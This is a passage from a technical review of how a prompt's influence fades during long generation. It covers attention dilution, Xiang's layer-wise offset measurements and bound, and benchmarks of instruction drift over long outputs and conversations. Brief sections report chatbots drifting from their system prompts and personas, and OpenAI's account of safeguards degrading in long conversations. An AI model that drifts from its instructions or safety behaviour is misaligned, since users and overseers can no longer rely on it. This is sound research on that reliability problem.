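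Scalable-Softmax can preserve an instruction only in heads that already score it well above the rest of the text. Suppose every prompt token scores g higher than every generated token. The ratio r is then n^(sg), and as the text grows, the prompt's share tends to one if sg is greater than 1 and to zero if sg is less than 1. With equal scores, the share is still P/(P + t). If the generated tokens score higher, the prompt loses attention even faster than under an ordinary softmax. Unlike Scalable-Softmax, split-softmax increases the prompt's weight directly.

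Nakanishi tested Scalable-Softmax on a model with 162 million parameters, trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. The model had to find a seven-digit number hidden in a longer text. When trained with Scalable-Softmax from the start, it usually found the number in texts up to about ten times the training length, while the ordinary model failed on all but short texts. In texts of 8,000 tokens, the ordinary model gave the number almost no attention in any head. Switching an already trained model to Scalable-Softmax helped much less. Before testing on long texts, Nakanishi changed a setting of the position encoding by a factor of 50 without retraining. This harmed the ordinary model even on short texts, so part of the gap may reflect how well each version tolerated the change.

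Later tests of Scalable-Softmax gave mixed results. In *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025), it improved retrieval from texts longer than those in training for almost every position encoding tried. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. At 1.2 billion parameters, Scalable-Softmax lowered the average score on 12 benchmarks from 48.3% to 42.1%, and at 3 billion the training became unstable and failed. However, they didn't tune the training settings for each method, and they used sequences of only 1,024 tokens, so their results don't show whether it would help with long texts.

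It is also unclear whether ln n is the right factor. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for tabular data, cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that attention needs this scaling to stay sharp. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the proof covers a special case. If N tokens score within u of the highest-scoring one, and the model multiplies all scores by β, those tokens together have at least N·e^(−βu) times its weight. To keep their combined weight from far exceeding its weight, β has to be at least about ln N / u. When all the other tokens score lower by the same fixed amount, N is n and the factor is proportional to ln n, but other patterns of scores need other factors.

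The measured factors vary between experiments. When Hayase and Karakida ran Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its training window of 8,192 tokens, it predicted best with a factor that grew like (ln n)² or slightly faster. They also repeated Nakanishi's experiment, in which a model learns a separate factor for each text length, and found growth closer to the square root of ln n than to Nakanishi's ln n. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) describes an experiment in which every head learned its own factors. A logarithmic curve fitted these factors worse than a horizontal line, and a logarithm raised to an adjustable power explained only 17% of the variation.

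Softpick, another modification that Zhao and colleagues tested, held up better. As they describe it, Softpick subtracts the average weight, 1/n, from each softmax weight and sets any negative result to zero, so a head no longer has to put surplus weight anywhere. Its inventors reported that it eliminates attention sinks. It raised the benchmark average to 49.2% and trained stably at 3 billion parameters. But it doesn't undo dilution, because tokens whose final weight is zero still count in the softmax sum. If a prompt token's softmax weight falls below 1/n, the head gets no information from that token.

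## How long the prompt leaves a trace in the model's internal state

The prompt offset shows more directly than attention weights how much of the prompt reaches a later token. Xiang measures it layer by layer:

Δₗ(t) = hₗ(x′, c, t) − hₗ(x, c, t).

Here h is the residual stream, x and x′ are the two prompts, c is the shared continuation, t is the position in c, and l is the layer.

### Measuring the trace

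Xiang used 100 pairs of each of four kinds of prompts: a Wikipedia sentence and the same sentence with one word replaced, two paraphrases, an English sentence and its French translation, and two unrelated Wikipedia sentences. The prompts averaged 26 to 32 tokens. Each prompt in a pair preceded the same eight unrelated passages of human-written Wikipedia text. A smaller set of 20 hand-written scenes, such as one in which rain in Paris becomes snow, gave similar results.

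Xiang studied Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion. Pythia's developers released copies saved throughout training, so Xiang could also follow how forgetting develops during training. Untrained versions with random weights served as a comparison.

The offset at a single token depends heavily on what that token is, so Xiang averaged it over windows of 16 tokens and kept only the part common to all the continuations. The windows lay at roughly doubling distances from the prompt, up to token 1,024 for Pythia and 2,048 for Qwen. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the size of the offset fell along a nearly straight line, so it shrank with distance roughly as t^(−α). The exponent α is the steepness of the line, and a larger α means the offset fades faster.

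With α = 0.6, the offset shrinks to about a quarter of its size (10^(−0.6)) between t = 100 and t = 1,000. With α = 1, it would shrink to a tenth. At α = 0.6, the offset halves each time the text becomes about 3.2 times as long, so each halving takes more tokens than the one before. It halves between 100 and about 320 tokens, and again by about 1,000.

Meanwhile, the internal states still vary as much from one continuation to another, so the shrinking trace becomes harder to pick out. Xiang compares signal with noise in squared units, so when the trace falls to a quarter of its earlier size, the ratio falls to about a sixteenth.

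### Training speeds up forgetting

These are the values of α, averaged over the four kinds of prompt pair:

| Model | Layer 1 | A middle layer | Last layer measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, untrained | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160m, trained | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b, untrained | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-1b, trained | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, untrained | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
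| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Beyond the first few layers, α is about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones. For example, in the last measured layer of Pythia-1b, 47% of the offset at t = 100 would remain at t = 1,000 before training, and 26% after it. The offset fades faster after training, even though training teaches a model to use its context, because an untrained network retains the prompt only by mixing every token into every later one.

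The trace of the difference between two prompts fades about as fast when the prompts are unrelated as when they differ in one word. In the last measured layer of trained Pythia-160m, α was 0.70 for unrelated sentences and 0.69 for a changed word. The trace faded slightly more slowly for translations (0.65) and paraphrases (0.59). A bigger difference between prompts leaves a trace that starts larger and stays larger. If α is 0.6, a trace that starts twice as large takes about 3.2 times as much text to shrink to any given level.

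The power law might come from the text that models are trained on. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, measured how much better two language models predict later words when the earlier words are in their original order instead of scrambled. In ten collections of writing and speech, the benefit per word fell roughly as one over the distance, up to nearly 1,000 tokens. A model trained on such text could therefore learn to rely less on distant words.

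But traces also fade roughly as a power law in untrained networks, which have learned nothing from text. Shuffling the sentences of the continuation changed these networks' exponents by at most 0.01. In trained models, shuffling slowed the fading in the deep layers. For one-word changes, the exponent at the last measured layer of Pythia-1b fell from 0.60 to 0.48. Fading therefore doesn't depend on anything learned from language, although the text does affect its speed in trained models. Xiang suggests that coherent text gives the deep layers recent material worth attending to, which displaces the prompt, but didn't test this.

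The power law is also less regular in Qwen. Between tokens 1,024 and 2,048, the exponent in every layer of trained Qwen2.5-0.5B dropped to between 0.23 and 0.57. In layer 1 it was 0.24, which means that doubling the length of the text removes only 15% of the offset, compared with 34% at an exponent of 0.6. Xiang ruled out several possible causes of this slowdown, namely a bias in the estimate, a difference between the prompts' first tokens, and headings or document boundaries in the continuation. In layer 1, the slowdown matches the fluctuations in attention described earlier. Whether it continues beyond 2,048 tokens is unknown, so extending the fitted lines to much longer texts is risky.

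### Why the trace must eventually fade

For a transformer with L layers and prompts of at most P tokens, Xiang proves that the final layer's offset is no larger than

C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t,

where C depends on the network but not on P or t. For large t, the offset is therefore O(P (log t)^(L−1) / t).

The proof goes up through the network one layer at a time. Let δₗ(i) be the size of the offset after layer l at the i-th token of the continuation. The continuation is the same in both runs, so δ₀(i) = 0. Each layer then satisfies

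δₗ(i) ≤ K₁ δₗ₋₁(i) + (K₂/i) Σⱼ≤ᵢ δₗ₋₁(j) + K₃ P/i,

where the Ks are constants. The K₁ term is the difference the token already carries from the layer below. The K₃ term comes from reading the prompt directly, and it shrinks as P/i because of dilution. The K₂ term is relay. Tokens of the continuation pick up traces of the prompt, and later tokens that attend to them receive those traces second-hand.

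In layer 1, no continuation token carries a trace yet, so only direct reading contributes and the offset is at most proportional to P/i. In layer 2, relay averages these traces over all the tokens so far. The average of P/1, P/2, …, P/i is about P ln i / i, which is larger than P/i by a factor of ln i. Each further layer can add another factor of ln i, for a total of L − 1. Relay can therefore greatly slow the fading but cannot stop it, because i eventually outgrows any fixed power of ln i.

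The theorem requires attention scores to be bounded, which the network's normalisation guarantees. It also requires the vectors to stay away from zero before normalisation, since rescaling a tiny vector would magnify a tiny difference. Xiang checked the second condition on sequences with up to 1,024 continuation tokens. It held by a wide margin in Pythia but by a small one in the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The theorem doesn't cover sliding-window attention, in which each token sees only a fixed number of recent ones, or Scalable-Softmax, whose scores grow with the length of the text.

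At the lengths measured, the bound is too loose to be useful for a trained model. Its constant C contains the same score-gap factor that made the limit on the attention share too loose, and C can also grow exponentially with depth. Even without C, the bound falls much more slowly than 1/t. For 12 layers, the expression above at t = 1,000 is still 42% of its value at t = 100, whereas 1/t would have fallen to 10%. The measured offsets fall faster than the bound, which is consistent with it but doesn't follow from it.

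Xiang also found support for the logarithms by solving a simplified network exactly. In this network, every head attends equally to all visible tokens, and each layer passes on the offset with a fixed strength. The offset fades with exactly L − 1 logarithmic factors. With one fitted strength per layer, the simplified network closely reproduces the curves of all 15 measured layers of untrained Pythia-1b. It does not fit the first layers of untrained Qwen, and no comparable model exists for trained networks.

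In the first layer of this simplified network, the offset is proportional to P/(P + t), so the trace fades slowly until the output is longer than the prompt. At t = 1,000, the trace of a 30-token prompt would be 13% of its size at t = 100, while the trace of a 2,000-token system prompt would still be 70%. Xiang's prompts had about 30 tokens, so the measured rates may overstate how quickly a long system prompt fades over the first thousand tokens of output.

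### Direct reading and relay in real models

An attention head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, so Xiang could split it exactly into the part from prompt tokens (the direct path) and the part from continuation tokens (the relay path).

In untrained Pythia-160m, relay explains why the prompt's trace lasts so long. In the last measured layer, the direct part faded with an exponent of 0.68, while the relay part hardly faded, with an exponent of 0.01. By the end of the text, relay made up 97% of the squared offset. Because attention is spread almost evenly across tokens, each token takes in a little of the prompt, and later tokens keep averaging over these copies.

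Early in training, the relay starts to lose some of the prompt's trace. By step 512, the relay part's exponent in the same layer had risen to 0.38, and the direct part's to 0.83. The results at the end of training are less clear, because the measured offset faded faster than either of its parts. Its exponent was 0.65, compared with 0.41 for the direct part and 0.23 for the relay part.

This can happen when the two parts point in opposite directions. In an invented example, the direct part is 10 and the relay part is −4 at t = 100. With exponents of 0.4 and 0.2, they shrink to about 4.0 and −2.5 by t = 1,000. The total falls from 6 to about 1.5, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.6.

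Some of this opposition is automatic, because any attention weight that moves off the prompt must go to the continuation. Xiang therefore trusts only the sum of the two paths in fully trained models. The evidence that training weakens relay comes mainly from the first few hundred training steps.

### When forgetting sets in

Up to training step 128, the prompt's trace faded almost as slowly in Pythia-160m as in an untrained network. In the last measured layer, α rose from 0.41 at step 128 to 0.52 at step 256 and 0.68 at step 512. By step 512, the model had been trained on about a billion tokens, less than half a percent of its training data. Over the same steps, attention beyond the first layer stopped being nearly uniform. In layer 1, α rose later, from 0.72 at step 1,000 to 0.96 at step 4,000, as the layer's attention shifted towards recent tokens.

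The onset can't be dated more precisely because Pythia's early checkpoints exist only at powers of two (*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, 2026). The onset falls in a period of rapid learning. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that Pythia-1B went from near chance to over 90% on a grammar test between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. Grammar depends mostly on nearby words, so learning it might draw attention away from the prompt, but nobody has tested this.

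Attention sinks are another possible cause, since attention weight on a sink doesn't spread information between tokens. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) changed a single word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how the change spread through Gemma 7B. The change altered the other tokens' states much more when they removed the special first token that normally acts as the sink. Sinks may therefore weaken relay in fully trained models. They can't have started the forgetting in Pythia-160m, though, because its first token still received almost no attention at training step 1,000, when the deeper layers were already forgetting quickly.

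### Cancelling dilution

To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens by ln(n/P), where n is the number of tokens visible at that point. Xiang left out the first token because it often acts as a sink. The increase keeps the prompt's share of attention near half in a head whose scores are otherwise equal, as the earlier formula implies.

The fading nearly stopped in untrained Pythia-160m, where α in the last measured layer fell from 0.35 to 0.06. In the trained model, α in that layer fell from 0.65 to 0.25. When Xiang tuned the boost separately for each head, α fell to about zero, and in some layers the trace grew as the text went on.

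These changes also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by 16% for the uniform boost and by at least 140% for the tuned version. A model disturbed this much might retain the prompt for reasons unrelated to dilution. To test this, Xiang applied an equally strong boost to a stretch of the same length at the start of the continuation. Perplexity rose by 10%, but α in the last measured layer fell only from 0.65 to 0.53. Disturbing attention therefore isn't enough to preserve the trace to the same degree.

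The placebo also lowered α in layer 6, from 0.56 to 0.34, about half as much as the boost on the prompt did. The first tokens of the continuation already carry traces of the prompt, so extra attention to them strengthens relay.

Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for forgetting in these networks. The evidence is strong for untrained networks, because their attention scores are nearly equal and the simplified model produces the fading from equal attention alone. In trained networks, the test shows only that enough extra attention to the prompt can keep its trace from fading. A trained head may also give distant or irrelevant tokens lower scores, and a boost that grows with the text would offset that too.

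Layer 1 of trained Pythia-160m shows evidence of this second effect. Its exponent in this experiment was 0.98, while equal attention gives about 0.7, so the attention scores themselves must have shifted towards nearer tokens. The test does not establish that the model makes good use of the trace it keeps.

### Early tokens have an advantage, and still fade

Other research on how information moves through transformers finds that early tokens have an advantage, which at first seems to contradict these results. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) derived an upper bound on how sensitive the last token's final state is to any earlier token. The bound adds up every route through the layers between the two tokens, each weighted by the attention along it. Information moves only forwards, so an earlier token has more routes.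 When they asked Gemini 1.5 to copy one digit from a long string, it did considerably better on the first digit than on the last, which it began to get wrong at a length of about 300.

"Over-squashing" is the compression of ever more input into a single vector. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that this affects the last token most, although the model predicts the next word from that token's vector alone. The 2024 bound treats attention weights as fixed, whereas Xiang's proof also allows for the prompt changing them.

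A formula in Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, helps to reconcile an early advantage with fading. It describes a network in which attention is uniform and nothing else carries information between layers. After H layers, the influence of a token at fraction x of the text is proportional to

(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!,

which is largest near the beginning. Adding this up over a prompt that fills the first P of n positions gives a total share of

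(P/n) · Σₖ (ln(n/P))ᵏ / k!,  for k from 0 to H − 1.

With two layers and a 30-token prompt, the prompt's share is 33% when the text has 300 tokens and 5.6% when it has 3,000. If every token had an equal share, the prompt would have 10% and 1%. The prompt has several times its equal share at both lengths, but it still loses most of its influence as the text grows. The logarithms arise here, as in Xiang's theorem, because each layer averages over tokens that have already averaged over earlier ones.

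Depth has the opposite effect to length. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that with attention alone, influence converges on the first token as layers are added. Real models also have residual connections, which let each token keep its own information from layer to layer and so favour recent tokens. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026), Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues estimated the strength of these connections in each layer. Using these estimates cut the average mismatch between predicted and measured influence from 0.62 to 0.09 across 30 combinations of models and datasets. Their results describe how influence is spread over a text of a given length, but not how a prompt's share changes as a model writes.

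### From small base models to chatbots

Xiang, an independent researcher, worked alone and ran all the computations on a laptop. The paper appeared in October 2026, and no other group seems to have published a replication or critique yet. The pattern holds across two model families and a roughly tenfold range of sizes, but the largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters. Marklová and colleagues found that the prompt's effect on the output also shrinks in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, over a much shorter distance of 100 tokens.

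The continuations had nothing to do with the prompts, whereas a chatbot's reply usually stays on the subject. In a preliminary run on the hand-written scenes, Xiang let the model write the continuation from the prompt, and α stayed within 0.1 of its value on human text. This makes the unrelated text less of a concern for the small models tested, but the result might differ for models that have learned to refer back to their instructions.

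None of the models in these offset measurements had received instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Xiang notes that the trace of a system prompt may fade at a different rate in a model trained on dialogue. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use the internal states at any layer to identify which of five categories of system prompt was in use, but the overall arrangement of those states changed only at particular layers. A prompt can thus leave a readable trace that has little effect on the rest of the computation. Because the paper compares layers, it doesn't measure how quickly the trace fades across tokens.

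In principle, the trace never disappears completely. *Language Models are Injective* (2025) proves that for almost all settings of a transformer's weights, two different prompts never produce exactly the same internal state. But computers round their numbers, which can erase a small enough difference. Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B two strings of ones that differed by one extra digit. After about 50 digits, the final states were nearly indistinguishable at the machine's precision. Varying the digits delayed this, so ordinary prose is probably much less vulnerable.

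Xiang averaged over 16 tokens at a time and over several continuations, which would flatten short peaks like those Liu and colleagues found in reasoning models. In Liu and colleagues' work, sensitivity to the opening word and attention to it were both higher near the beginning, but the two remained linked after correcting for position. If prompts work the same way, most of the average trace could fade while the model still picks up an instruction clearly at the few tokens where it is relevant.

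## Whether long outputs keep following their instructions

A prompt influences a model's output both directly and through the text the model has already written. A user sees only the finished text, which mixes the two influences, so researchers need to test separately whether the output follows the prompt.

### What the text carries by itself

In Xiang's free-generation probe, a classifier could still recognise the prompt's language after 512 tokens, but not a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. With only 32 texts per prompt, a classifier sometimes scores slightly above 0.5 by chance. When Xiang split a single prompt's outputs into two random groups, the 95th percentile of accuracy was 0.58 to 0.63. The accuracies for language were well above that, at 0.81 and 0.84.

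The negative results are weaker evidence because the classifier used only word counts from a short window, 32 tokens for Qwen and eight for Pythia. Eight tokens are usually enough to recognise French but rarely enough to recognise a news report. If the prompt was changed from rain to snow, the classifier could detect the change only when the window mentioned the weather. Someone reading the whole text might notice differences that the classifier missed.

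The probe also tests whether a difference survives, not whether the model obeys the instruction. To test obedience, Xiang gave two chat-trained Qwen models the instruction "answer only in French" and had them write 2,048 tokens. The model with 1.5 billion parameters stayed in French throughout in 84% of its outputs, compared with the 31% already mentioned for the model with 0.5 billion.

Neither figure shows that the instruction weakened along the way. An output counts as a failure if it leaves French anywhere, so the score has to fall with length even if the model is equally reliable at every token. If the risk of a first violation is λ at each token, the share of outputs still compliant after t tokens is

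(1 − λ)ᵗ.

If each token carries the same 1 in 1,750 risk (λ) of breaking the instruction, 75% of outputs still follow it after 512 tokens and 31% after 2,048. Compliance therefore falls with length even if the prompt's influence doesn't fade. Scoring each position separately doesn't solve this problem if violations last, because outputs that have switched to English accumulate. The clearest sign of fading would be a λ that rises with position.

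### Single long outputs

The best-known measurement of decline within one output concerns facts. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, had LLaMA2-70B write Wikipedia-style biographies of 500 people. An automated pipeline split each text into single facts, about 44 on average, and checked them. Only 45% were correct. To see whether the errors came late, they computed a semantic drift score:

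SD = max over k of ½ · (share of correct facts before k + share of incorrect facts from k on).

A biography that is entirely right up to some point and entirely wrong afterwards has a drift score of 1. The average was 0.78. Facts in random order would also get more than 0.5, because the score uses the most favourable split, so Spataru and colleagues compared the biographies with shuffled versions. More than 40% had a significantly stronger separation between correct and incorrect facts than chance would produce. GPT-4 got more facts right (54%) but had the same drift score.

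This probably has little to do with the prompt losing its influence. In 37% of the biographies, the best split fell within the first tenth of the facts, when the person's name was only a few sentences back. In a typical failure, the model gave a correct occupation and then invented a career. The first facts in a biography are often the easiest to know or guess, and once a model has stated them, it can either stop or invent more. Cutting each text off at its split point raised the share of correct facts to 82%, but discarded more than half of the correct ones.

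He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, tested instructions more directly. They asked for outputs of 5 to 500 sections and set requirements for particular sections: a first word beginning with a given letter, a given keyword, and a given theme. Such instructions suit the question because a model can't infer the keyword for section 40 from the text of section 30. Most models, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1, met the requirements in outputs of up to about 50 sections. In the 500-section task, no model met them in more than 40 of the 100 sections that had requirements. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 produced fewer correct sections in that task than when asked for 200 sections.

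Many of the missing sections were never written, though. No model completed a request for more than 50 sections. Asked for a 100-section story, GPT-4o mini stopped after 959 words on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 176. Other outputs jumped from an early section straight to the last. The count of correct sections therefore falls both when a model breaks an instruction and when it never reaches one, so it doesn't cleanly measure how adherence changes with position. He et al. attribute the early endings to the prompt dropping out of the context window, but these outputs are much too short to push it out.

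A further experiment suggests that much of the failure comes from a few decisions about when to end the output or start a new section. He and colleagues blocked the end-of-output token until the last section and raised the probability of each new heading when it was due. On the 100-section task, these changes raised Qwen2.5-7B's average output from 445 words to 15,651, or 78% of the requested length.

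He and colleagues also traced how much attention two Qwen2.5 models gave to the requirements while writing a 40-section diary. Attention jumped at the start of each new section and fell in between, which fits the idea that a model uses its instructions at a few positions and not at most others. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the jumps ended after about 1,500 tokens and the text became repetitive. The loss of attention may have caused the repetition, but the repetition could equally explain the missing jumps, because a model stuck in a loop no longer starts new sections. They treat the traces as correlational.

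Models often stop short at more ordinary lengths too. In *LongWeave* (2025), a benchmark with targets of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, most models missed longer targets by more. Qwen-long averaged 647 tokens when asked for 1,000 and only 1,734 when asked for 8,000. Output length had no direct correlation with the task score, so a short answer could still score well. An experiment that scores only the text models produce will therefore contain few late positions to examine.

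### Instructions after long reasoning

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens of reasoning between the instruction and the answer, and that reasoning usually doesn't have to follow the instruction. For example, if the answer has to be in French, the reasoning before it may be entirely in English. The model then gets little help from its own text in following the instruction and has to rely on the original request.

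*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that accuracy at following constraints declined steadily as reasoning grew longer. Harder problems call for longer reasoning, which could distort this comparison, so the researchers also changed the length themselves, first during generation and then through reinforcement learning. Training that favoured longer reasoning again harmed adherence. One explanation they offer is that longer reasoning puts more distance between the request and the answer.

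But distance can't be the only factor. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) manually compared answers written with and without reasoning for all 541 prompts of IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, and more than 1,000 prompts from a second benchmark. Reasoning made the model break some constraints and satisfy others that it had missed when answering directly. Since reasoning always put more text between the instruction and the answer, distance alone would have only made the results worse. The content of the reasoning also matters, because restating a constraint there brings it closer to the answer.

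### Conversations between chatbots

Most of the evidence on drift comes from conversations. Li and colleagues had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the incoming message with a test question, and had the chatbot under test answer that instead. The test was therefore no harder in round eight than in round one, and the questions couldn't affect the original conversation.

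Researchers wrote 100 system prompts, each instructing a chatbot to do one of five things: answer multiple-choice questions in a certain way, play a character, use a format, remember facts or speak a language. A short program scored each answer between 0 and 1. Across 200 conversations with randomly paired prompts, the average score fell gradually over the rounds.

The chatbot also began to follow the other speaker's instruction, which it had never seen. If its partner's prompt demanded constant joy, the chatbot's own replies tended to become more joyful too. Fading alone can't explain this, because a chatbot that only lost its prompt would return to its default manner. This one was picking up its partner's instruction from the partner's messages. Li and colleagues also ran the test with the partner's system prompt left empty, and concluded that the partner's instruction had not caused the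 original drift.

Having two chatbots talk to each other may itself cause some drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the view that, without a human partner, a model's character converges on whatever its training reinforced most. If so, some of the decline seen in these conversations wouldn't occur with human users.

### Fifty turns with changing instructions

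In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) prepared the user's messages in advance to avoid self-chat. Their benchmark has 1,400 conversations of 50 turns, in which a simulated user asks everyday questions and sets constraints drawn from real chat logs, such as a ban on pronouns. A language model judged every reply separately, and was correct on 94% of a set of test answers. They tested ten open-weight models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

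Average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last when the first message stated a single constraint. It fell by 38% with three constraints stated together, and by 63% with three introduced one after another. The 63% figure overstates the drift, because a reply had to satisfy every constraint introduced so far, and the number rose from one to three. A model that followed each constraint 80% of the time throughout, independently of the others, would fall from 80% to 51% accuracy without any drift.

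In the most informative conversations, a new constraint replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Each time, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41, and then often fell faster than it had after turn 1. So models get worse at following an instruction because it came many turns ago, not simply because the conversation is long.

This pattern is also evidence against the simplest form of dilution, in which attention is spread evenly over the context. A constraint introduced at turn 41 would then immediately share attention with forty earlier turns. The model should follow it poorly at once and only slightly worse over the next ten turns, since they lengthen the context by only a quarter. The results show the opposite, so models seem to give recent user messages a large advantage that then wears off. Replies written under the previous constraint may speed up the decline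 by serving as examples of different behavior, but Canaverde and colleagues didn't test this.

Some models had context windows too short for the whole conversation, so the software dropped the oldest turns. That could explain part of the decline in conversations with a single constraint. It can't explain the 27% fall in accuracy in another set of conversations, which added or replaced constraints at random, because every active constraint there was at most 15 turns old.

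Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best. It lost up to 12% when it had a single constraint, a constraint that was replaced, or one that changed randomly. It lost 25% with three constraints at once and 40% with three in sequence, and ended below 60% in both of those cases. It is one of Google's lighter models, and scores by position for the strongest models released since then don't seem to exist yet.

### When the persona changes

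*ContextEcho* (2026), a broader test of frontier models, measured how far 23 models from 10 organisations departed from their usual assistant persona in long coding sessions, rather than how well they followed explicit instructions. When researchers followed selected models for up to 1,500 steps, some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Neither the model's family nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted the size of the effect. Compaction, which replaces the history with a summary to save space, did not reliably reset the persona. If context length alone caused the drift, shortening the context should have helped more consistently.

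The subject of a conversation matters too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal states during simulated conversations, 100 in each of several fields, lasting up to 15 turns. The states moved far from the assistant persona in conversations about therapy or philosophy, but only slightly in coding and writing. The models had no system prompt, so the experiment did not test whether they kept following one.

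Developers have seen similar problems in use. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were sometimes less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, the chatbot correctly mentions a suicide hotline at first but many messages later gives an answer that violates the safeguards. Safety training is stored in the model's weights, which are the same at every token, so dilution of the prompt can't explain this directly. The accumulated conversation must be outweighing a trained tendency. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that after it began giving GPT-5.5 Instant summaries of earlier safety-relevant context, safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

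### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A decline can also come from the model imitating its own errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models looked up some numbers and added them to a running total at each step. The steps stayed equally simple, but accuracy per step still fell, partly because mistakes already in the context made new ones more likely. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), it occurred at every model size from 4 to 32 billion parameters and disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

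Hiding all but the most recent turns from Gemma 3 12B let it work correctly for much longer. This result fits self-conditioning, since hiding the turns removed most of the model's past errors from the context, but it also fits dilution, since the context was shorter. Telling the two apart requires comparing histories of equal length with different numbers of errors.

Self-conditioning applies to instructions too, as when one English paragraph in a French story makes another more likely. It could also explain the results for replaced constraints in the 50-turn conversations. A new constraint has not yet been violated, so adherence recovers, and then the first violation makes the next more likely. Fading, unlike self-conditioning, should raise the risk of a violation even in outputs that have followed the instruction perfectly so far.

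### Harder material and forced length

Late parts of a task are often harder than early ones, as in the biographies. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) controls for this by using chains of implications between random symbols, where every step is the same kind of inference. At the longest length, 128 steps, all five instruction-tuned models were right every time. The weakest small reasoning model, an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 70% (confidence interval 48–86%).

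The experiment weakens the idea that a long chain alone makes models fail, but we can learn less from it about long outputs. The instruction-tuned models were expected to answer briefly, so most of the length was in the question, and the models that could write out a long trace were the ones that made mistakes. The difficulty of each step also matters over longer runs. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, models correctly maintained a counter that they wrote down and increased by one at every step, but models from the same family had failed to keep a correct running total, which required a lookup and a two-digit addition.

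Experiments can create a decline by making a model continue after it has finished. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) blocked the end token and forced ten models to write 16,000 tokens of fiction. A judge model scored passages at fixed depths, and quality fell from about 5 out of 10 to 2.5. When models could stop naturally, on prompts asking for at least 2,000 words, 90 to 93% of the texts were coherent in every passage judged and did not end in a repetitive loop. The comparison is imperfect because the forced texts were also longer and were scored differently, but it suggests that forcing models to keep writing is a poor test of how they behave in ordinary use.

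The same problem affects Xiang's test of French. Some of the models finished their stories well before token 2,048 and filled the remaining space, sometimes with remarks about the instruction itself. In a second test, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct ended its replies naturally while an English-speaking user kept asking for the next chapter. The French share of its replies fell slightly from 0.90 in the first turn, then stayed between 0.81 and 0.87 over the next seven. This test covered only 32 conversations.

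### Sampling noise

At each step, the model may randomly pick an unlikely token and then have to continue from it. This is more likely to happen in a longer text. Most systems reduce the risk by excluding improbable tokens. One common rule, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up, say, 90% of the probability. Temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and higher values make unlikely tokens more probable.

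Roush and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the number of tokens that top-p typically allowed from 2 to about 90,000. At temperature 2, coding agents solved none of 100 software problems with top-p and 51 with top-nσ, a rule whose set of allowed tokens doesn't change with temperature.

At temperature 1, however, every sampling rule that excluded unlikely tokens gave nearly the same decline in the forced 16,000-token stories, with scores falling from 4.8–5.2 at the start to about 2.5 at the end. At temperature 2, top-p stories were incoherent from the first passage rather than getting worse gradually. In a sweep of forced 8,000-token outputs, top-nσ at its strictest settings kept average quality between 4.2 and 4.7 at every temperature from 0.7 to 3. Sampling noise can therefore ruin a long output, but it doesn't explain the gradual decline at ordinary settings.

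A prompt's fading influence and random sampling can reinforce each other. Roush and colleagues hid facts in novels and asked models to retrieve them. As the text grew from 8,000 to a million tokens, the entropy of the answer's first token rose from 0.02 to 0.37 nats, meaning that the models became less certain. At temperature 1.5, the models retrieved 59% of the facts with top-p sampling and 75% with top-nσ. An instruction that has partly faded might fail in the same way, because a permissive sampler gives other tokens more chances even when the right one is still the most likely. Xiang's free-generation probe sampled without excluding any tokens, so some of its language switches may have started with a single improbable word.

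### Designs that can isolate fading

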